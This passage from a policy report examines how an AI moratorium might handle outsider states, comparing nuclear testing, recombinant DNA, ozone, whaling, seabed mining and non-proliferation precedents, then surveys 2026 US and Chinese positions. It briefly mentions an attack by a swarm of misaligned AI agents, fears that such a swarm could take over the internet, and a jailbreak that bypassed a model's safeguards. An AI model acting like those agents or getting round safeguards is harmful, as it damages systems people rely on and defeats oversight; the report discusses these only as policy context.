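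Foreign citizens could still go home, and many of the best researchers at American companies are Chinese. Member states could try to stop them, but human rights law protects the right to leave any country, with limited exceptions such as national security. A government that barred thousands of foreign engineers from leaving would also discourage others from coming.

Paying researchers to stay may work better. MIRI proposes funding jobs for them in safer research, which would also make them more expensive for an outsider to recruit. One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to give Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. But AI companies pay their top researchers far more than the Soviet Union paid its physicists, so matching those salaries would be expensive.

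### The case for force, and against it

Scher and colleagues argue for force on the grounds that a single superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. They compare an outsider's creation of one to a mass nuclear exchange. They also argue that states would attack a project they feared whether or not a treaty mentioned attacks, so writing the conditions for an attack into the treaty could make attacks rarer and easier to predict.

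The argument for a strike is weaker if each developer adds only its own share of the risk. It also depends on whether the strike works. Suppose an outside project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a strike has a 50% chance of ending the project permanently. The strike would reduce the risk by five percentage points. If it also had a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, and the two disasters were equally bad, the members would gain nothing.

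A strike might only delay the project. The outsider could rebuild underground or spread its chips among many sites, and members would then know less about the project than before the attack. The outsider could also decide that it needed powerful AI to defend itself.

Force would also be very hard to justify under the UN Charter. Article 2(4) prohibits the threat or use of force against another state, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues argue that the speed and scale of the danger may require states to act before that point. Some governments and lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is not an armed attack, and most would probably reject the comparison. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which Israel called self-defence.

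Members could promise not to treat one another's strikes as aggression, as Article XII of the draft provides. That promise would not affect the rights of the attacked state, which never agreed to it, and Article 103 of the UN Charter gives the Charter priority over other treaties. The Security Council could lawfully authorise force, but any permanent member could veto it. Threatening to bomb a state until it joined would not bind it, because the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if a state's consent was obtained by unlawful force or threats.

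Outside states would also have a strong argument that the arrangement is unfair. American and Chinese companies would keep the powerful models they have already trained, while other countries could not build their own. The United States and China could amend the agreement without any other member's consent, and their inspectors would approve medium-sized training runs everywhere. India has long made a similar complaint about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep weapons that it denies to others. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

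MIRI proposes offering smaller states access to the coalition's computing clusters, technical help and a share of the costs. This could make membership worthwhile for a country that mainly wants to use AI, but it would not satisfy one that objects to needing permission from Washington and Beijing.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also threaten sabotage even without a moratorium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using this threat as a deterrent, loosely modelled on nuclear deterrence, and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

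Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a state that sees a rival trying to dominate the world through AI to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The state could start with spying and covert interference in training runs, then hack data centres or their power supplies, and finally bomb them. Knowing this, neither side would try to dominate. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the United States and China are already close to this situation. They recommend making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres away from cities.

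This kind of deterrence could in principle restrain an outside superpower, because it does not depend on that country's consent or its need for foreign chips. It would also apply to the members, whose own data centres would be targets.

Critics doubt mutual sabotage would be stable. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy researcher, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that AI has no red line as clear as a nuclear launch, and that a government could not be sure of seeing or stopping a rival's project. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, raised similar doubts about the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after a visible attack, whereas sabotage would have to come first, without the attacker knowing for sure how far its rival had got.

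The research on verification mostly supports the critics. Governments could find and threaten a huge data centre, but they might not know what it was training, and they would probably miss the small clusters where much of the research takes place. The threat is more credible against a project that needs hundreds of thousands of chips in one place than against one that doesn't.

### A small state, China or the United States

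These tools are best suited to outside states like the United Arab Emirates, where G42 is based. The country depends on American chips, its banks need dollars, and it has no nuclear weapons. If the United States and China both joined a moratorium and cut off its supplies, G42 could keep using its existing chips but could not replace them. Scher and colleagues expect that without enforcement, the next closest country would take a couple of years to catch up with the two leaders, so members would have time to try economic pressure before considering harsher measures.

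A small state can hold out if its government is willing to endure the consequences. North Korea developed nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, and those weapons now make an attack on it extremely dangerous. A frontier AI project would be harder for such a country to hide or supply than a nuclear weapons programme because the AI project would need so many imported chips, but algorithmic progress would gradually reduce that difference.

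China would be a far more difficult outsider. Export controls would continue to limit its computing power, and members could tighten them by ending H200 sales and lowering the threshold for rented chips. But China has its own chip industry, capital and researchers, and it can retaliate. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and Washington made concessions to restore supplies. An attack on Chinese data centres would risk war with a nuclear power. Members could realistically use pressure to delay Moonshot and DeepSeek and to make joining more attractive to Beijing.

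If the United States stayed out, member states would lose most of these tools. The foreign direct product rule is American law, dollar sanctions depend on the US Treasury, and Washington could veto any Security Council resolution. The other countries would still control TSMC, ASML and most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, so they could in theory stop the supply of new Nvidia chips. But Taiwan and South Korea would have to cut off the country they rely on for military protection. Even if they did, American developers already have most of the world's AI computing power and could keep training on it for years.

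## How did earlier moratoria deal with those outside them?

Earlier moratoria seldom stopped an outsider that was determined to continue, but most of them lasted despite having one. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer dealt with outsiders best. It restricted members' trade with non-members in the chemicals it controlled and later paid poorer countries to join, while industry was finding substitutes. The moratorium on nuclear tests that began in 1958 ended in less than three years, when one of its own members resumed testing.

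### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 through parallel announcements rather than a signed agreement. President Dwight Eisenhower had offered to suspend US tests for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks began in Geneva, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first three days of November. *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (Eisenhower, 1958) made these tests public, but the United States kept to the halt, and none of the three countries tested again until September 1961.

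Each government attached its own conditions to its pledge not to test. The Soviet Union pledged in August 1959 not to resume testing unless "the Western Powers" did, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Atom Tests*. Britain promised not to resume while the Geneva talks remained useful. The American promise expired at the end of 1959, and in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower promised only to announce any new tests in advance.

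France had not promised to refrain from nuclear testing and was about to have a bomb. In November 1959, the UN General Assembly asked it not to test. France exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and three more by the end of April 1961. Nigeria broke off diplomatic relations in protest, but nobody had a legal means of stopping France. The Soviet bloc accused Washington and London of not trying to stop the tests, and Czechoslovakia claimed in a statement held in the United Nations archive that they supported their ally's tests.

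On 15 May 1961 the Soviet Union threatened to resume nuclear testing if France continued its own tests. It announced its return to testing on 30 August and exploded a device two days later. According to a chronology published by the rights group ICAAD, the American negotiator in Geneva pointed out that France had not tested since the May threat.

The French tests gave the Soviet Union an excuse to resume testing, but were probably not its main reason. The CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), an estimate completed on 7 September, gives two principal motives. Soviet military leaders wanted to test new designs, most urgently for defence against missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev wanted to intimidate the West in the crisis over Berlin. In its announcement, the Soviet Union blamed the West's "threatening attitude" over Berlin, according to Realtime 1960s' *Soviets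 to Resume Nuclear Tests, Claim to Have "Super-Bomb"*.

The CIA's estimate does not mention France. The agency was guessing at an adversary's motives, so the omission proves little by itself, but the dates also suggest that French testing did not prompt the Soviet Union to resume. The Soviet Union tolerated French testing for 18 months, spent many of those months preparing its own test sites, and resumed testing when France had paused. The estimate adds that Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume first and take the blame.

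The Soviet breach did far more damage than the French tests. Within a week, Kennedy ordered the resumption of American underground tests (*Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, 1961). Britain agreed to test alongside the United States, although Moore found in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* that British ministers did not want to resume and that neither the military nor the scientists lobbied hard for it. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003).

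In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. France and China refused to join. Kennedy's advisers hoped the treaty would isolate China and even considered joint military action with Moscow against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev did not respond to American hints. China tested its first bomb in 1964. The treaty survived because the United States and the Soviet Union could keep testing underground, and because neither China nor France was close to matching them.

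France became legally bound to stop atmospheric nuclear tests without joining the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Australia and New Zealand sued it over fallout in the Pacific, and in 1974 the International Court of Justice held that public promises by the French president and ministers to end the tests were legally binding. A government that refused to join an AI treaty could bind itself in the same way, but a company could not, because the ruling concerned declarations by states.

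France in 1960 was also a much weaker outsider than a leading AI developer would be. It was years behind and could not have overtaken the members while they held back, whereas a developer a few months behind could. The Soviet pledge is still a useful warning because its wording left unclear whether "the Western Powers" included France. A promise to pause while "competitors" do would be open to the same dispute.

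### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about creating bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from tumour viruses. No law backed the request, but Berg later wrote that everyone had complied with it.

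The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, in California, replaced it with safety precautions that were stricter for experiments judged to be riskier. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound institutions that received NIH money, and an institution that ignored them could lose its grants. A company without such grants had no duty to follow them.

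One of those companies was Genentech, co-founded in April 1976 by Herbert Boyer, who had signed Berg's letter. Large drug companies mostly said they would follow the guidelines voluntarily, and they had practical reasons to. Congress was considering bills that would have covered industry, and an accident could have led to lawsuits and much stricter rules. Companies also recruited and worked with university scientists who were used to the guidelines. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on everyone doing recombinant DNA work in the city, including companies.

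Companies were less cooperative where the guidelines threatened production or trade secrets. They objected to a ten-litre limit on many cultures, which was too small for manufacturing, and did not want to disclose their projects. The NIH responded with a voluntary registration scheme that protected confidential information. Congress never passed the bills, and the NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 as scientists came to think the risks were smaller than they had feared.

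Rules that covered only some competitors could affect who won. In the race to make human insulin in bacteria, a Harvard group that wanted to use natural human DNA had to take its work to a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech and its academic partners built the gene chemically, which the guidelines restricted less, and in 1978 they succeeded first. They broke no rule. Their method also had other advantages, so the guidelines explain only part of their lead.

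The known breaches came from researchers bound by the guidelines. In 1977 a university laboratory in San Francisco, also working on insulin, used genetic material that the NIH had not yet certified for the purpose. The public learned of it months later from the journal *Science*. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. The NIH took away some of his grants. It could penalize him for an experiment abroad because he needed its money at home.

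Frontier AI developers depend on private investors and customers, so a government could not restrain them by threatening to withdraw research grants. In a moratorium, they would also give up far more than biologists did in 1974, when hardly anyone was selling products made with recombinant DNA. Biotechnology companies' good behaviour in the late 1970s is mildly encouraging for voluntary AI pledges, but those companies had reason to expect a law if they behaved badly.

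### The Montreal Protocol, 1987

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed it in September 1987. Its drafters worried that factories would move to countries that did not join.

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing the listed chemicals from them within a year of the treaty's entry into force in 1989, and a 1990 amendment also barred exports to them. Members also agreed to ban imports from non-members of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. They considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, but decided this was impractical.

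Article 4 also allows trade with a non-member that the parties find to be in full compliance. A government that objects to joining can therefore avoid the penalty by following the same limits. Taiwan could not join but followed the limits anyway, partly to protect its exports.

China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991, and India and South Korea joined in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. Trade probably mattered a great deal to South Korea, a large exporter of appliances and electronics. China and India had refused to join without financial help. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, with a first budget of $160 million that would rise to $240 million if China and India joined.

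A rival explanation is that replacing CFCs became cheap. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Electronics companies found other ways to clean circuit boards, some cheaper than using CFCs. If stopping costs little, a country has little reason to free ride, whatever the trade rules.

Substitutes better explain why the main producing countries agreed so early, since most had joined before the import bans began. Trade and money better explain why other countries joined later. The causes also reinforced each other, because a company could invest in substitutes more confidently once a treaty guaranteed that its competitors would also have to stop using the old chemicals.

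Universal membership in the Montreal Protocol did not prevent cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although production should have ended. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China through further measurements. They detected the illegal production from air samples, without inspectors entering a factory. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again.

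AI researchers have borrowed the idea of trade restrictions. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal for an international organisation that would certify states. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Such restrictions would hurt a small exporter much more than a developer with a large home market. AI also has no equivalent of the new refrigerants, which customers accepted because they did not care which gas kept their refrigerators cold. A developer that has stopped training cannot supply customers who want the most capable model.

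### Commercial whaling since 1982

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero from the 1985–86 season. The whaling convention exempted any member that objected to the change within 90 days. Norway, Japan, the Soviet Union and Peru objected, so they remained in the commission without being bound by the moratorium.

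The United States used two laws to put pressure on countries outside the whaling moratorium. The Pelly Amendment lets the president ban imports from a country whose nationals undermine an international conservation programme, even if that country has no duty to follow the programme. The Packwood-Magnuson Amendment required the government to cut such a country's fishing rights in American waters by at least half. In 1985 the United States halved the Soviet Union's allocation, and the Soviet Union stopped commercial whaling two years later.

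Japan agreed to withdraw its objection to avoid sanctions, and the US Supreme Court upheld the agreement in 1986. But the United States was already giving more of its fish to American boats, and by 1988 Japan had lost its allocation anyway, which left Washington without its main means of pressure. Japan continued to kill whales under an exception for scientific research, then left the commission in 2019 and openly resumed commercial whaling.

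Norway kept its objection to the whaling moratorium and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. The US government formally found that Norway was undermining the moratorium but imposed no trade sanctions. Norway was a NATO ally, and a trade dispute could have damaged other American interests.

The moratorium bound Iceland at first because its parliament decided in February 1983, by one vote, not to object to the commission's decision. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that exempted it from the moratorium. Several members refused to accept the reservation, but Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006. The United States later responded with diplomatic measures and again imposed no trade sanctions.

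The moratorium still achieved most of its purpose. Commercial whalers killed more than 10,000 whales a year at the start of the 1980s and have killed roughly 1,000 or fewer in recent years. Falling demand for whale meat helped. It also helped that whaling does its harm one whale at a time, so Norway's catch does not undo what the other countries have saved. An outsider that could build a catastrophic AI model on its own would be harder to tolerate.

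The objection procedure is the main warning for drafters of an AI treaty. If an international agency lowered the limit on training runs as algorithms improved, the states with the most to lose could use a right to object to exempt themselves each time. Forbidding reservations would stop a state from leaving and rejoining on better terms, as Iceland did.

### Deep-sea mining and the American permit

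The International Seabed Authority, created under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, controls mining of the seabed beyond national waters for its member countries. It has issued contracts for exploration, but its members have not agreed on rules for commercial mining. Nearly 40 governments had called for a moratorium or a pause by mid-2025. The members have never adopted one, though the lack of rules has had much the same effect.

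The United States is not a member of the Authority. Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) explains that the country claims the right to license mining in international waters as a freedom of the high seas, under a 1980 statute. The Metals Company (TMC), a Canadian business, had spent years exploring the Pacific under the Authority's system, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. In early 2025 it applied under the American statute instead, through a US subsidiary. That April, President Trump ordered officials to speed up such permits.

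TMC still had no permit to mine in November 2026. In April, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles applications, found that TMC's paperwork met the legal requirements. By then the company was asking for about 65,000 square kilometres, up from 25,000 in its first application, according to the Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. To certify the application, NOAA next has to confirm that the company has the money and technology and that its plan meets the statute. A draft environmental study, public comments and a final study then come before the decision.

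Certification has slipped from the end of October to mid-December because NOAA needed time to review more than 1,600 public comments, according to The Metals Company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026). Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) says the December decision will be on the licence and permit themselves, but the company's account is more precise. TMC now expects the permit before it commissions its equipment in the last quarter of 2027. In the spring it had expected to finish by the end of March 2027, as Reuters' *TMC Seabed Mining Application Meets US Federal Requirements* reported.

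Campaigners have tried to stop the project through the American process. *We told the US government to reject TMC's deep sea mining application* (Lowrey, 2026) presents the objection of one group, the Deep Sea Mining Campaign.

The Authority's members cannot cancel an American permit, but they have some influence over the businesses involved. TMC's parent company is Canadian, and Canada belongs to the Authority. The law of the sea convention makes each member responsible for ensuring that its nationals, and companies they effectively control, follow the rules on the international seabed. TMC's partner Allseas, whose ship would collect the minerals, has its headquarters in Switzerland, another member. The Authority could also act against the exploration contracts held by TMC's subsidiaries. In July 2025, its governing council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were complying.

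None of this had stopped TMC by November. The US, as the outside state, may offer funding as well as a permit, since the company says it is in talks with US agencies about money for a processing plant. Investors seem to approve, as TMC's shares rose 13% on the morning it announced NOAA's new date.

This is the closest precedent for an AI developer that uses a non-member state to avoid a collective rule. Suppose Canada joined an AI moratorium and the United States did not. Cohere, which is based in Toronto, could try to continue its work through an American subsidiary. Canada could prohibit that if its law covered foreign companies under Canadian control, much as the seabed convention requires. But it would have to be willing to enforce that law against a business the United States welcomed.

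The move would be easier for an AI developer than it has been for TMC. TMC must take a large ship to a known place, and it has waited more than 18 months for a permit. No federal law in the United States requires a permit to train an AI model. A Canadian developer with access to American chips could start training as soon as it had moved its work, and the other members might not learn of the training run until it was over.

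### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*), but North Korea has kept its weapons.

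Members treated outsiders unevenly. After India's first test in 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their controls. In 2008 the group exempted India so that it could buy civilian nuclear technology. The United States sanctioned Pakistan, then lifted many of the sanctions when it needed Pakistani help after the attacks of September 2001. An outsider could reasonably conclude that the penalties would last only until it became useful to the members.

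The treaty has nevertheless done better than many people expected. In 1963 Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states by the 1970s, as Burr and Montford recount. There are nine today. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that the treaty usually gets credit for keeping the number down, although American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany also reduced their need for a bomb. Four nuclear-armed states are outside the treaty, a serious failure that the world has so far survived. According to the draft, the world would probably not survive even one outsider with a superintelligent AI.

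Finke suggests that if a non-member gained a realistic chance of overtaking them, members of an AI treaty without an exit clause might be able to leave lawfully, because the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal after some fundamental and unforeseen changes of circumstances. He would rather give members an explicit right to leave on four months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Four months is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

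### Penalties, substitutes, visibility and numbers

The table compares the cases on four conditions that affected how much an outsider mattered.

| Case | Penalty for outsiders | Acceptable substitute | Could others detect the activity? | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Protests and threats | None during the moratorium; underground tests after 1963 | Yes for most tests, less so for small underground ones | Four states |
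| Recombinant DNA | Loss of grants, for funded institutions only | Safer laboratory methods | Hardly | Many laboratories |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Trade bans | Other chemicals and processes | Yes, through air samples | A few dozen producers at first |
| Commercial whaling | US sanctions, seldom imposed | Other meat and oils | Mostly | A few whaling nations |
| Deep-sea mining | None effective so far | Metals mined on land | Yes, by watching ships | A few companies |
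| Nuclear weapons | Export controls and sanctions, with exceptions | Protection by an ally | Tests yes, preparations not always | A growing number of states |

Trade penalties worked best when many countries imposed them automatically. South Korea could not expect an exemption from the ozone treaty's penalties merely because it was friendly with the United States, whereas Norway and India were exempted from penalties that the United States controlled. If an AI agreement let one powerful member decide each penalty, that member would probably be lenient with its allies. A penalty also works only while the thing it withholds remains valuable, and American fishing rights did not. Chip controls could likewise weaken as an outsider learned to make its own chips.

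Substitutes may have mattered more than penalties. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere while they could still test underground, and they never agreed to stop both. For AI, the closest substitute would be continued use of existing models and of specialised systems for medicine or science. That could satisfy a government that wants cheaper health care, but would not satisfy one that wants military superiority or a developer that hopes to build superintelligence first.

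Members also need to detect a breach soon enough to respond. In 1958, experts at Geneva estimated that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect above-ground tests as small as one kiloton, but only 90% of five-kiloton underground tests. Disagreement over inspections helped to prevent a ban on all tests. Like small underground tests, AI training runs are hard to detect, because satellites cannot show what a data centre's chips are doing. A breach could therefore remain as private as the one in San Francisco in 1977.

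An agreement is easier to negotiate when there are few capable actors, but each of them is harder to replace. Three governments arranged the 1958 moratorium within months, and it collapsed when one of them left. The whaling moratorium survived losing Norway, Iceland and Japan because none of them could undo it alone. Frontier AI has few leading developers, as nuclear testing did, but the followers are much closer behind than France was in 1960. None of these moratoria held for years against an outsider that could overtake its members and badly wanted to.

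## Would the governments of the leading developers impose a moratorium?

Neither the United States nor China looks likely to impose a moratorium soon. President Trump has publicly refused to slow AI development, and he could veto any bill that would pause it. Chinese officials have agreed to talk about the risks but reacted coldly to the best-known American proposal for a slowdown. But the US government has already forced one developer to withdraw two models for security reasons, so it does not object to every kind of restraint.

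### What President Trump has said

Trump's position shifted during 2026. In June he signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. After the Hugging Face attack in July, he raised the possibility of further controls, Semafor reported.

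By September Trump had turned against restraining AI. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he told the UN General Assembly on 22 September, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He was referring to superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than people, but he uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind and has told his administration to do the same.

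Four days later, after a summit in Washington with Chinese President Xi Jinping, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he said the United States led China by a year or more and accused others of wanting to stop American progress. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord, which leaves the companies to regulate themselves.

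Amodei thinks democracies have room to slow down by as much as they are ahead. Trump claims a bigger American lead than Amodei does, but wants to keep all of it.

### When the government held models back

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the order required Anthropic to suspend all use by foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers.

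Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. Amazon had told the government that a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards, gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic called the jailbreak "simple" and said that other companies' public models had similar weaknesses.

The department let some approved organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. According to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releases, including those of future models.

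Anthropic had to comply with the order. Its legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the department's controls on civilian technology. US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, which would explain why the order covered Anthropic's staff. The government did not need Anthropic to have signed anything, and it could presumably send a similar order to Microsoft or Safe Superintelligence.

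Export controls would be an awkward way to impose a moratorium, though. They restrict who may receive a model, so a developer could keep training with American staff. An order like the one in June could still disrupt training badly, because American developers employ many foreign researchers. A developer would probably then argue in court that Congress wrote the law to control exports, not to halt research at home.

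Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Because this was only a request, OpenAI could legally have refused, but the order against Anthropic had shown what the government might do next. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", and Altman objected to "the government picking the customers".

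Both interventions concerned access to finished models, and the one against Anthropic ended within three weeks. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the outcome as a way to strengthen American leadership in AI. The two cases are good evidence that the administration will act quickly against a particular model it considers a security threat, but weak evidence that it would stop every developer from training its next model.

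### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a moratorium, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently prohibit developing superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a review process. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

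Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which would force it to dissolve. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that a developer had already built.

The sponsors' press release, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that either exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* cites a summary with a broader definition, which covers any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so.

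A developer could argue that today's models match people at many tasks but do not exceed them at most tasks, so the choice between those wordings could decide whether the permanent ban applied to the developer immediately. Either test would be harder to apply than a limit on computing power, because a company and a prosecutor could disagree about what counts as human performance.

The ban would apply to any "person or entity", so an American developer would have to stop whether or not it had signed a pledge. The ban would not normally apply to Moonshot's work in Beijing. For developers abroad, the bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls. The president would still have to negotiate the agreements.

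The Los Angeles Times reports that the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, which fits the other reports, although MeriTalk dates its introduction to 3 September. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. On 30 November Casar was still promoting it as an alternative to Amodei's plan.

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Sanders and Casar had asked their party to make the bill a top priority if that happened. They would have to reintroduce it, because bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends. If it passed, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including many Republicans.

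A law narrower than a moratorium is more likely to pass. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, ExecutiveGov reports. Such a law could also cover developers that have not signed a pledge, but it would probably regulate their training without stopping it.

### What China has said

When Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay in September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" with many provisions aimed at China. Both reactions appear in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary on a conservative American site hostile to Amodei.

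The Chinese complaint has some basis. Amodei's plan starts with coordination among democracies and brings in authoritarian governments afterwards, "to the extent this is possible". It also keeps American export controls, so China would have to accept limits on its developers while the United States went on restricting their access to chips. China could also fairly object that a plan drawn up without it is not global.

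But rejecting Amodei's plan does not mean rejecting every moratorium. China's AI Safety Governance Framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement, the same danger that worries Amodei. Yet some Chinese researchers are working towards recursive self-improvement. Two days before Amodei's September essay, a group of 33 published a road map towards it called "The Last AI Built by Humans". Some of the group work at ByteDance, and others at the Shanghai AI Laboratory or at two leading universities. The road map has five stages, and in the last one AI rewrites the methods used to improve its successors.

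### The US–China dialogue

The September summit produced two agreements on AI. The governments set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, and they promised a communication channel for AI incidents. Even the name of the dialogue differs between them. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council on the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". China's Foreign Ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

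The White House gave no start date for the incident channel. The Greek news site InfoCom noted that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. The channel could still be valuable if AI agents from one country attacked computers in the other, because both governments could use it to establish that the attack was an accident.

The governments planned their next exchange for November, but no result is publicly known. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei applauded the White House for its steps towards a hotline and further cooperation, but linked to the September announcement rather than anything newer. Neither government's summary of the agreements mentions slowing down. Trump seemed to rule out deeper cooperation when he said of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up."

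### Amodei's two essays

Amodei wants both governments to go further than this, though not as far as a halt. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that developers must slow down enough for safety work to keep up, because AI has begun to speed up AI research and the Hugging Face attack showed what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He fears that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

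He proposed three steps. First, frontier developers would give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, to check whether the developers keep their safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally and called on governments to require it of other developers. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments.

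The November essay turns these steps into an outline for American legislation. As Hot Air summarises them, its five principles would require:

- a risk assessment before a developer trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, as well as before release
- testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, with government power to block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable
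- embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, on the model of bank supervision
- a wait, initially 60 to 90 days, before a developer uses a much more capable model to improve its successors
- capability thresholds above which a developer could not train or deploy a model until it met safety and security requirements

Amodei wants a law because he does not expect every company to cooperate. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," he writes, in a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. Under his proposal, states could pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies that obeyed the law could still be sued for harm caused by their carelessness.

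Amodei rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI could bring great benefits, and because he thinks developers can build it safely. Yet his last principle could lead to a moratorium within the United States. If no American developer met the requirements for the next threshold, the agency would have to block all of them from crossing it, and this would bind Microsoft as much as Anthropic.

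### The other proposals

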